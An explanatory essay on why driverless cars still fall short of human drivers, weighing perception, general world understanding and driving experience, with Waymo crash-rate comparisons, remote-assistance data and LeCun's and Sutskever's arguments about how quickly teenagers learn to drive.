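# Why driverless cars still fall short of human drivers: perception, understanding of the world, or experience

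## What gap is being explained, and what are the three explanations?

A driverless car uses software to drive itself, with no person at the wheel. Waymo, which grew out of Google's 2009 self-driving car project, runs driverless taxi services in several American cities. By August 2026 its cars had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). But they still keep to limited areas, and some scenes that most people manage, such as a police officer waving traffic around a crash, have proved very hard for them. Yet people learn to drive in tens of hours. Engineers and researchers explain this gap in three ways. Some think the cars do not see reliably enough in rare conditions. Others think they lack the general understanding of objects, people and social rules that people have long before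 their first driving lesson. Still others think the cars need more practice.

### How a driverless car works

A driverless car starts with data from its sensors. Cameras pick up colour and text, so they can read signs and traffic lights. Lidar measures distance by bouncing laser light off surfaces, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo uses all three. Tesla relies on cameras alone, with eight on its Cybercab, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Satellite positioning and motion sensors track the car's own movement, and many systems compare all this data with a detailed stored map to locate the car precisely on the road.

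In the classic design, described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), the sensor readings then pass through four stages. Perception turns them into a description of what is where and how it is moving, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead travelling at four metres per second. Prediction estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the car's path and speed, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. A mistake early in the chain carries through to the later stages. In a 2024 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Self-Driving Cars*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave the example of software mistaking a child for a garbage can. Prediction then assumes the object will stay at the kerb, so nothing prompts the planner to slow the car.

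Engineers like the chain because they can inspect and replace each link separately, but its weakness is in how the links work together. Developers may tune perception on detection scores that have little to do with planning, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. A car parked well out of the way can then count for as much as one pulling out in front of the vehicle.

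End-to-end networks are a response to this. A single neural network turns sensor readings into driving commands or a path, and training adjusts the whole network at once, working backwards from errors in the final driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages of training. The network first learns to imitate recordings of competent human drivers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it tries out actions, often in simulation, and receives rewards for safe and smooth ones. Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with such a network in 2024.

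The label "end-to-end" covers more than one design. It describes how a network is trained and leaves its structure open, as Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has pointed out, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo trains its own system end to end, but the system contains three modules. One fuses the sensor readings quickly and precisely. Another is a vision-language model, a large model trained on images and text from many sources, which gives it knowledge from outside driving. A decoder combines the two, predicts what others will do and proposes a path, which a separate program checks against physical limits and traffic law. Even in a merged network, an engineer can ask whether a failure came from seeing, anticipating or choosing, though the answer is harder to get when there is no intermediate description to inspect.

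SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains the grades. Up to level 2, a person drives or supervises at every moment, even if software steers and brakes. At level 3, the software drives but a person must take over on request. A level 4 car needs no human driver within limited service areas, and a level 5 car, which nobody yet sells, would need no human driver anywhere. Waymo's taxis are level 4. The "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" feature in Tesla customers' cars is level 2, so a human supervises the miles it records.

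### Three different gaps

The claim that driverless cars fall short of human drivers can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

One measure of the gap is crashes per mile, and by that measure driverless cars may already do better than human drivers. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers on the roads where the company operates.

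Driverless cars also handle a narrower range of roads and situations than human drivers do. A driverless system may run only in certain places, on certain roads and in certain weather, which together make up its operating domain, while a person with a licence can drive nearly anywhere. Lee's history of Waymo shows how long the last part of this gap takes to close. The company reported that its safety drivers had to take over only about once every 5,000 miles in 2016, and in 2018 it ordered some 60,000 vehicles. The service it launched that year kept safety drivers for about two more years and stayed very small for some time after that. Lee attributes much of the delay to rare scenes, above all crashes and fires, which a car might encounter once in 10,000 or 100,000 miles and where the normal rules of the lane no longer apply. A safety driver can take over in such a scene, but a car without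 one gets stuck if it can't cope. The size of an operating domain is an imperfect measure of skill, though, since it also depends on licences, maps and having staff nearby to fetch a stranded car.

There can also be a tradeoff between crashes and range. Software that stops whenever it is unsure will rarely kill anyone on a city street, but it will cause traffic jams and may block a fire engine. If a company lowers its crash rate this way, its cars still fall short of human drivers, but in range instead of crashes.

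Driverless cars also seem to need far more driving than people do to learn. A learner who practises for fifty hours at 30 mph covers 1,500 miles. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as putting the data needed for safe unsupervised driving at roughly 10 billion miles. The two figures probably don't measure the same thing, because the learner already has years of experience of seeing and moving about. But a car could match people on crashes and range and still have needed thousands of lifetimes of driving to learn. That would matter to anyone asking how human and machine learning differ, but hardly at all to a passenger.

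### The three explanations as claims that evidence could upset

Serious researchers all agree that a car needs some way to see and some practice. The dispute is only about which single improvement to existing cars would close most of the gap.

The perception explanation is that driverless cars need better information about what is around them. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "the AI can only make sense of what it sees". Waymo found that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed.

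The general-understanding explanation is that driverless cars lack the knowledge of physics, people and social rules that everybody uses in driving but nobody learns by driving. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that the bottleneck is moving from perception to reasoning, though they do not regard perception as solved. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes beside it may be physically clear, so a car with a perfectly accurate list of objects and positions would still need to know what fire does to have a reason to turn around.

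The experience explanation is that driverless cars need more practice at driving itself, on real roads or in simulation. Musk's figure reflects the weaker form, in which the quantity of training data matters and miles with a person supervising count. Waymo takes the stronger form. It maintains that there is "no substitute" for rider-only miles, with no human driver in the car, because a supervising human unconsciously smooths over situations that the software would otherwise have to face. Each company's position suits its interests, as Axios notes of Waymo, whose head start consists largely of rider-only miles. In 2026 Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion supervised miles, and Carscoops reported that an unsupervised version still did not look close. This counts against Musk's figure as a threshold much more than against the general idea that miles help.

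Each explanation makes different predictions about the same four kinds of evidence. One kind involves a perfect-perception driver, a program in a simulator that receives the true positions and speeds of everything it needs, so it makes no perception errors.

| Evidence | If perception matters most | If general understanding matters most | If experience matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect-perception driver | Drives about as well as a careful person | Still fails in odd scenes | Drives badly until it has had enough practice |
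| Adding general knowledge, for example through a vision-language model | Changes little | Brings a large gain, mostly in rare scenes | Brings a gain that shrinks as miles grow |
| Adding miles | Helps where the miles contain new visual conditions; better sensors help more | Brings diminishing returns, since the next odd scene is new again | Brings continued gains, rare scenes included |
| Errors that remain | Objects missed, mislabelled or seen late, often in fog, glare or darkness | Objects correctly detected, their meaning misread | Whatever was scarce in training, of either kind |

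These tests are less clean than they look in the table. In the simulator tests of *Patronus* (2026), a system that pairs a planner with a reasoning model, the planner immediately receives the exact position of every object within 60 metres, even a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. The project therefore treats its scores as an upper bound on what the same planner could do with real sensors. A high score is weak support for the perception explanation, because the simulator supplies positions that no sensor could detect and that a human driver would have to guess. A low score is more informative, because better perception could not have raised it.

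### A ball between parked cars

Writers have long used the same example to argue that driverless cars need general understanding. A ball rolls into the street from between parked cars, and a human driver expects a child to run after it. Adams's *Self driving cars and the child-ball problem* quotes a version from 2012, The Next Web (2021) used it to illustrate common sense, and Yu and colleagues use it again in 2026. Something similar happened on a real street in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child crossing near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, as The Autopian's *A Self-Driving Waymo Hit A Kid* reported.

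Suppose the car is doing 25 mph and can brake at seven metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. If it starts braking half a second after the child appears, it needs about 14.5 metres to stop, including the 5.6 it travels before braking. If the child steps out 10 metres ahead, the car hits the child at about 18 mph.

Better perception would shorten the half-second delay. The software has to find a small, low, fast-moving ball, tell it from a plastic bag, and then detect the child from the first bit of arm or leg visible past the bumper. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov had objects emerging from behind parked cars in mind when he told Understanding AI that "Milliseconds really matter." Halving the delay in the example lowers the impact speed to about 11 mph, which may well save the child's life but doesn't prevent the collision.

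General understanding helps before the child appears. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) breaks this kind of inference into five steps for training a vision-language model: describe the visible scene, pick out the unusual sign and why it matters, state the hidden event it may point to, suggest a response, and turn that response into a simple command, such as slowing down while keeping the lane. In the ball example, the hidden event is a child behind the parked cars. A car that has already slowed to 15 mph when the child steps out needs 6.6 metres to stop, which leaves more than three metres to spare, even with the original half-second delay.

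Adams thinks that programming a car to expect the child is easier than programming its response. The objection has some force. A car that brakes hard for every ball, bag and pigeon will annoy the drivers behind it, and one of them will eventually run into it. The software therefore has to judge how likely a child is to appear and how much to slow down given that likelihood.

Experience could produce the same slowing without any notion of a child. If the training data includes enough balls in enough streets, and the human drivers slowed down each time, a network that imitates them will slow down too. Simulation can add cases that are too rare on real roads, including ones in which the child does run out. But a person who has never seen a toy drone drop into the road, or a dog's lead trailing out from behind a van, will probably still slow down. A network that has learned only about balls may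 not, unless its training has covered enough similar cases for the habit to generalise.

### Why the explanations overlap

Expecting a child to appear also changes what the driver sees, because it changes where the driver looks. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar observation: drivers check the blind spot before changing lanes, because a car there would change their decision, but not when driving straight on. The paper's software does the same. It looks at the scene in low resolution and chooses a provisional action, then inserts imaginary objects at many positions to find where one would change that action. It looks in high resolution only at those places and at the detected objects on which the action depends, and repeats the check until the action stops changing. On three driving datasets, it chose the same action as a full high-resolution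 look would have given on about 98% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels.

So seeing well depends partly on knowing what one is about to do. However, Pham and colleagues measure agreement with their own full-resolution detector, so their method saves computation but finds nothing that detector would miss. Their map also shows where an object would matter, but not how likely one is to be there. The gap between two parked cars is on the map with or without a ball, and it takes some knowledge of children to see that the ball makes the gap more dangerous.

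Thirumalai was defending extra sensors when he remarked on what the AI can see. His point holds for a pedestrian in fog, but it has a limit here too. No camera, lidar or radar on the car can be counted on to detect a child crouching behind a parked van, yet the software can still slow the car in case a child is there.

Experience overlaps with both perception and understanding, since practice can teach a network what a half-hidden child looks like and what tends to follow a ball into the road. Yu and colleagues argue that weak reasoning can also amplify perception errors. The general knowledge in a vision-language model also comes from training on a great deal of data, but that data comes from outside driving. General understanding and accumulated experience therefore differ in where the learning took place, though the finished behaviour may look the same.

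Suppose a car hits the child. If the ball never appeared in the car's record of detected objects, perception failed. If the ball was recorded and the car held its speed, an investigator cannot tell from the record alone whether the software lacked understanding or experience. To find out, the investigator would have to stage a version of the scene that no car in the fleet had met, with the drone or the dog's lead in place of the ball, and see whether the car slows.

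## How do driverless cars compare with human drivers today?

Crashes are the easiest of the three gaps to measure in the United States, because companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to NHTSA and Waymo also publishes its mileage. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It estimates an 82% reduction both for crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle and for crashes in which anyone reported an injury.

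These percentages are based on very different numbers of crashes. The airbag figure is based on about 80 crashes against an expected 437, and the serious-injury figure on about three against an expected 58. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if the police report classifies it that way, and it marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three missed cases would double the count, though the reduction would still be about 90%.

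Deaths are too rare to compare separately. At the human rate in the largest outside study, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, and Waymo says it needs more miles before it can draw a conclusion.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers estimate a human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the company's cars run. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They divide the number of crashed vehicles by the miles driven, then adjust the result.

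One adjustment accounts for location, because crashes are more common in dense districts, where taxis spend much of their time. Suppose people crash twice per million miles in a county's suburbs and six times in its centre. If local people split their driving evenly between the two, they average four crashes per million miles. But if Waymo drives three quarters of its miles in the centre, the fair comparison is a human rate of five.

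Another correction is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate by nearly half. It does not correct the human rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The researchers also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo's rate counts every Waymo car that crashes, so a human rate based on crashes would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

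Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo still can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports of crashes involving highly automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where a person was driving, they had 736 crashes, many of them trivial. They read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%, and counted the "maybe" cases against the driverless cars.

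That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same regions and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the reduction Waymo itself reported.

The two comparisons agree less well city by city:

| Area | Rider-only miles through June 2026 | Injury crashes, Waymo, through June 2026 | Police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 |
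|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 84% fewer | 3% more |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 87% fewer | Not covered |

The Austin exception is weak evidence because it comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. Waymo has since driven nearly 40 times as far in Austin, and its crash rate there is now well below human drivers' rate.

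The small gap in San Francisco is harder to explain. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that it may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. The choice of human drivers probably matters too, because Teoh and colleagues compared taxis that mostly worked in the city with people driving across the whole urban region, including Oakland. Their rate for human drivers is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of that difference, and most of the rest presumably comes from weighting the benchmark towards the busy streets where the taxis drive. So 35% probably understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco, but the 90% estimate depends heavily on those weights being right.

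By Waymo's count, its cars reduce some types of crash much more than others. Average drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. The reduction in rear-end crashes is much smaller, from 169 to 88, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Among two-vehicle crashes in the Insurance Institute study, a driverless Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead in only two, while another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 13. Most of these 13 were presumably the other driver's mistake, but a car that brakes unexpectedly can also help cause a crash from behind.

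### Objections to the comparison

Waymo supplies the mileage in both comparisons. American companies have to report crashes but not miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and no other company publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. The insurers' trade body NAMIC says it still needs credible data on the frequency, severity, cause and repair cost of claims, according to Washington's *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (2026).

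The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that in 25 million miles of driving, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. The reduction was still 90% compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the Insurance Institute's sample were empty. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that the reduction in airbag deployments is about as large as the reduction in injuries. This is a good reply for crashes per mile.

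The risk of moving a passenger includes the risk from miles the car drives empty. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If a car drives two miles for every mile it carries someone, an 82% reduction in risk per mile becomes about 64% per passenger mile. That figure applies to someone choosing between a Waymo and their own car, but human taxis also drive empty between fares, so Waymo's advantage over them is probably larger.

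### The average driver and the attentive driver

The human benchmark measures how people actually drive, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues note that this differs from how well a person can drive, and they caution that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a service safe. The average is the right comparison for public health, because a robotaxi ride may replace a trip with any of these drivers. But software that never drives drunk or distracted could beat the average without interpreting a street scene any better than a sober, attentive person does.

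Waymo therefore also compares its software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, which it calls NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). Nobody records how many miles people drive in that state, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for this driver and instead tests the model in simulations of real crashes. In 2022, Waymo's researchers reported results from reconstructed fatal crashes in which the simulated driver had to respond to someone else's mistake. The NIEON model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

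By this measure, the software had about a third fewer collisions than an attentive person, a much smaller advantage than the 95% reduction in serious crashes compared with the average driver. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the simulation covers only situations that have already become dangerous. It doesn't count earlier caution, such as a person slowing down at the sight of a ball or the software keeping to the speed limit. It also uses crashes that a real driver failed to avoid, so it misses scenes that people handle easily and the software does not.

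"Human-level" can mean as good as the average driver or as good as an attentive one. Waymo's cars perform much better than the average driver in the places where they run. They also seem to react to other road users' mistakes at least as well as an attentive driver, but the evidence for this comes from the company's own simulations. Neither comparison tests whether the cars understand an unfamiliar scene as well as a person does.

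### What the crash figures leave out

Neither comparison includes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles. In the Insurance Institute's data, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways. The five areas get almost no snow, so the figures don't cover winter roads. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests the taxis spent far more of their time on slow streets, but confirming it would require mileage by speed limit.

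Waymo can avoid a road or a kind of weather until it is satisfied with its software, so its crash rate reflects only the driving it has chosen to do. This is sensible for safety, but a low crash rate can't show how well the software would drive on the roads or in the weather Waymo avoids.

### How much help do the cars get from people?

Remote assistance also extends what the cars can do. When the software's confidence is low, the car sends a request to a staff member, who looks through its cameras and answers, usually within seconds. The car keeps control while it waits and can reject the advice. The newsletter Changing Lanes gives the example of a construction zone where misplaced and fallen cones make it unclear which lane is closed. Waymo's staff also check whether a car is clean or occupied, and suggest paths around obstacles.

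Nobody outside the companies knows how often driverless cars ask remote staff for help. According to the Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven American companies the senator asked refused to disclose the rate. Waymo wrote in its letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that requests per mile have fallen and that its software resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. It also wrote that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, which drive more than four million miles a week in total.

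The fleet averages about 24,000 miles an hour, or roughly 340 miles for each of the 70 agents on duty. They can't be driving thousands of cars, but if each request took a minute to answer, they could handle about one every six miles. The real rate may be far lower, but the size of the staff alone doesn't rule out frequent help.

A power cut in San Francisco showed that driverless cars can request help faster than staff can respond. On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of the city lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from staff before crossing. At about 5 pm, requests began to exceed what staff could handle, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service an hour later. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in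 the affected area that day, though some were due to ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

These stops show a limit on the conditions the cars can handle rather than a worse crash record, and they are hard to attribute to a single cause. Waymo says its cars recognised the dark signals in the vast majority of cases, which suggests that many saw the scene correctly but weren't confident enough to act. A person who knows the rule for a dark signal, or watches what other drivers do, doesn't need to ask for help. Waymo has since added a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. This reduces the number of requests for help, but it depends on somebody noticing the blackout.

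Human help can also make things worse. The report from Senator Markey's office describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote agent gave the car wrong information.

### Tesla and the Chinese services

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025. In July 2026 it claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At the crash rate Waymo uses as its human benchmark for Austin, average drivers would have had about 0.9 airbag crashes over that distance, so a clean record could easily be luck.

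The service has grown since. In October, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimated the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and opened a review of a petition that accuses the cars of speeding in school zones. The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, had eight crashes in the two months after its launch (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four happened in driverless service at no more than about 5 mph, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, and the two that caused injuries happened during faster tests with a driver aboard. A crash rate can't be calculated from these eight crashes without the number of miles driven.

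Tesla's remote staff may also do more than Waymo's. As a last resort, they may drive a stuck car themselves at up to 10 mph. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from a newsletter critical of the company, Motorhead (2026) counts five interventions by remote operators in recent federal crash reports and argues that they cast doubt on Tesla's claim to level 4.

China also has large driverless services. Baidu's Apollo Go reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, a much larger scale than Tesla's. But a ride count isn't enough to compare its cars with human drivers, which would require the miles driven, the number of crashes and a human benchmark for the same streets. Waymo's results can't be applied to other companies either, because their cars use different sensors and software and drive on different roads.

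### Which gaps have closed?

Waymo's cars now crash much less than the average human driver on the surface streets they serve. Their advantage over an attentive driver is probably smaller, and it is too early to say anything firm about deaths, freeways or other companies.

Driverless cars can handle more places and situations than they used to, but still far fewer than human drivers can. Waymo's cars carry hundreds of thousands of passengers a week without a driver, but only in selected areas and with people on call for situations the software can't handle alone. Measuring the gap fairly would require knowing how often the cars request remote help in each kind of situation, which the companies don't publish.

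Driverless cars have not narrowed the gap with people in how much driving they need to learn. Waymo's rider-only miles alone equal the practice of about 180,000 learners who each drive 1,500 miles, and that total can only grow. The gap would narrow only if a new system reached the same standard with far less driving, as a teenager seems to do.

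## Does the speed at which teenagers learn to drive show that general understanding matters most?

People learn to drive with far less practice than driverless cars need. Yann LeCun uses this difference to make the best-known argument that the cars fall short because they lack a general understanding of the world. In the late 1980s, LeCun built the convolutional neural network, a design that image-recognition software still uses, and he later spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He left in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which develops the kind of software he thinks the argument supports.

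### LeCun's argument, step by step

LeCun has used almost the same comparison for years. In *Learning From Observation*, an essay on what 2020 might bring, he asked how it is that many people can learn to drive fairly safely in 20 hours when programs that imitate drivers need hundreds of thousands of hours and reinforcement learning needs millions. In February 2022 he compared the same 20 hours with the millions or billions of labelled examples used to train the best driverless systems, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). Four years later he told a summit in India, "We're missing something big" (Gairola, 2026, *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*). In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, LeCun (2026) asked where his level 5 car was, given that 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and AI systems can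 already pass the bar exam and prove theorems.

The argument has four steps:

1. A teenager who has never driven can learn in about 20 hours.
2. Software needs vastly more driving than that and still falls short.
3. The teenager learns faster because of a world model, an internal model that predicts how a scene will change, including in response to one's own actions. Children build it years before they drive, mostly by watching.
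4. So driverless cars lack such a model, and machines will learn as quickly as people only once they have one.

In *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning*, LeCun gave the podcaster Lex Fridman two examples of the role of the world model. A person driving beside a cliff knows that turning the wheel towards the edge will send the car over it. A program that learns purely by trial and error has to go over the edge thousands of times before it links the action to the result, and needs millions more attempts to avoid the mistake in every setting. Similarly, a teenager who has never driven on snow still knows that it is slippery and that the car may skid.

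In a talk, LeCun (2022) put the question about teenagers next to a chart of what babies learn in their first 14 months, such as that hidden objects still exist and that gravity pulls things down. He thinks babies learn this mainly by observation, since they can hardly act on the world at that age.

In the 2022 ZDNET interview *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, LeCun nevertheless called it "entirely possible that we'll have level-five autonomous cars without common sense". He said companies would have to map the whole world, write special rules for odd cases and collect data on every strange situation they could. He expected such cars to be brittle and compared them with the hand-designed image-recognition software that neural networks displaced after 2012.

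LeCun's claim is therefore about the cheaper and more robust way to build a driver. Cars without a world model could match people's crash rates, and even the range of conditions they can drive in, without refuting him. But this is hard to reconcile with his more recent talks. At a conference in Paris, he offered the absence of level 5 cars as evidence that machines do not understand the physical world, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. If enough engineering could produce a level 5 car without common sense, the absence of such cars may show only that the engineering is unfinished.

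### What the two numbers measure

The 20-hour figure is approximate. LeCun gives 15 in O'Reilly's *Architects of Intelligence*, and other people quote 10 or 30. A factor of two or three hardly matters when the claimed difference is in the thousands, but it does matter what standard learners and driverless cars each have to reach. Someone with 20 hours of practice can get around, but new drivers crash far more often than experienced ones. LeCun told ZDNET that a driverless car has to cause a fatal accident less than once every 200 million kilometres, and a learner can pass a driving test without being nearly that safe.

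The figures for cars are also imprecise, because companies report how far their cars have driven, which may be much more than the software needed. Waymo's 271 million rider-only miles come from running a taxi service. Some of those miles helped improve the software, others only confirmed that it worked, and nobody has published the minimum driving needed to produce the same car.

In a fair comparison, the software would be trained only until it drove as well as a new licence holder. That would narrow the gap, but the software would probably still need far more than 20 hours.

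### Good eyes by the age of five

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, took up LeCun's comparison in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever remembered being excited about cars at five, and was fairly sure he could already recognise them well enough to drive. Children that age are mostly at home and see little variety, so he doubted that a large amount of visual data explained this ability. He suggested that evolution may have built in much of human vision because our ancestors depended on it for so long.

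If a teenager's vision is more or less ready-made, they can spend those 20 hours learning everything else. A car that had to learn to see would need much more data even if it understood the world equally well. Sutskever's version therefore supports the perception explanation at least as much as it supports LeCun's.

The speed at which teenagers learn to drive is weak evidence that general understanding matters most. Recognising a car from the pavement is much easier than judging the speed of an oncoming one or noticing a pedestrian in dark clothes at night. Also, a five-year-old with excellent eyesight would drive terribly even if they could reach the pedals, so something besides the ability to recognise cars must develop between the ages of five and sixteen.

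Sutskever doesn't think vision is the whole explanation either. He notes that people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, though these skills are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people may have a better way of learning. LeCun mentions mathematics to make a different point, that machines now do it very well but still can't learn to drive in 20 hours. The two points are compatible because LeCun's is about how well machines perform after training and Sutskever's is about how quickly people learn.

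Sutskever thinks part of that better way of learning is a robust sense of how well one is doing. Reinforcement learning researchers would call this a value function, an estimate of how things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece can learn from the mistake without finishing the game. Similarly, a teenager at the wheel immediately notices when they are driving badly and can correct it without a teacher. "After 10 hours, you're good to go," Sutskever said.

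Sutskever believes a program could learn the same things without a good value function, only more slowly, so having one would explain quick learning better than it would explain good driving. The teenager's sense of danger also depends on perception and understanding of the world, since feeling alarm at drifting towards a cyclist requires seeing the cyclist and knowing what a collision would do. Sutskever said he had opinions about the missing learning principle but couldn't discuss them in detail, so other researchers can't yet test his idea.

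### Does childhood count as training?

Another reply to LeCun is that the teenager isn't really a beginner. An essay on the forum LessWrong (2026) compares people with large AI models, which learn from a huge body of general data in pretraining and then adapt to one task in a much shorter stage called fine-tuning. Its author writes that people "are fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". If so, comparing 30 hours of lessons with everything Waymo's software has processed sets only the last stage of the teenager's learning against all of the software's.

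LeCun accepts most of this. He told Fridman that people who appeal to background knowledge are right, and that the big question is how anyone acquires it. The disagreement is about whether engineers already know how to give a machine what people learn in childhood.

LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, slightly more than the 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text he estimates a large language model is trained on. He assumes that the child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that two million optic-nerve fibres each carry about one byte per second. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, and Patel, in the June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, both object that people born blind are just as intelligent as everybody else. This suggests that people's general understanding doesn't come from the sheer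 volume of visual data, but it is weaker evidence about driving, which requires sight.

Watching alone may not be enough for machines either. In his slides, LeCun presents V-JEPA 2, a model trained on a million hours of video, as progress towards a world model. A million hours is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and four-year-olds don't spend every waking hour watching something new. Children probably learn more from each hour than current software does, whatever they learn first.

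#### Is the car's computer too small?

The LessWrong essay suggests that the main limit on driverless cars is the size of the neural network they can carry. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for roughly 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, so if each counts as one parameter, a crude comparison, it is more than a thousand times larger. Larger networks can generally reach the same performance with less data, so a car's smaller network may need more miles of driving.

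The author also points out that both Waymo and Tesla already train their software in learned simulators, neural networks that generate artificial driving scenes, so the lack of a learned model to practise in can't explain the gap. LeCun would not count these simulators as world models. He says that world models should predict the consequences of actions in abstract terms, and his slides specifically exclude simulators and video generators.

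Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of practice with all of Waymo's data. In a comment on the essay, he proposed instead letting any existing general learning algorithm spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then giving it 30 hours in real cars. He is confident that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person, because otherwise somebody would already have done this instead of building what Waymo and Tesla have built.

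This is a strong answer because it identifies a gap that remains even if the software is given a childhood's worth of experience. Its weak point is concluding that nobody can close the gap because nobody has. Giving software eighteen years of varied experience would be expensive, and a company preparing to launch a taxi service has little reason to try. Models pretrained on general text and images are the closest existing approximation, and how much they improve driving is a separate question.

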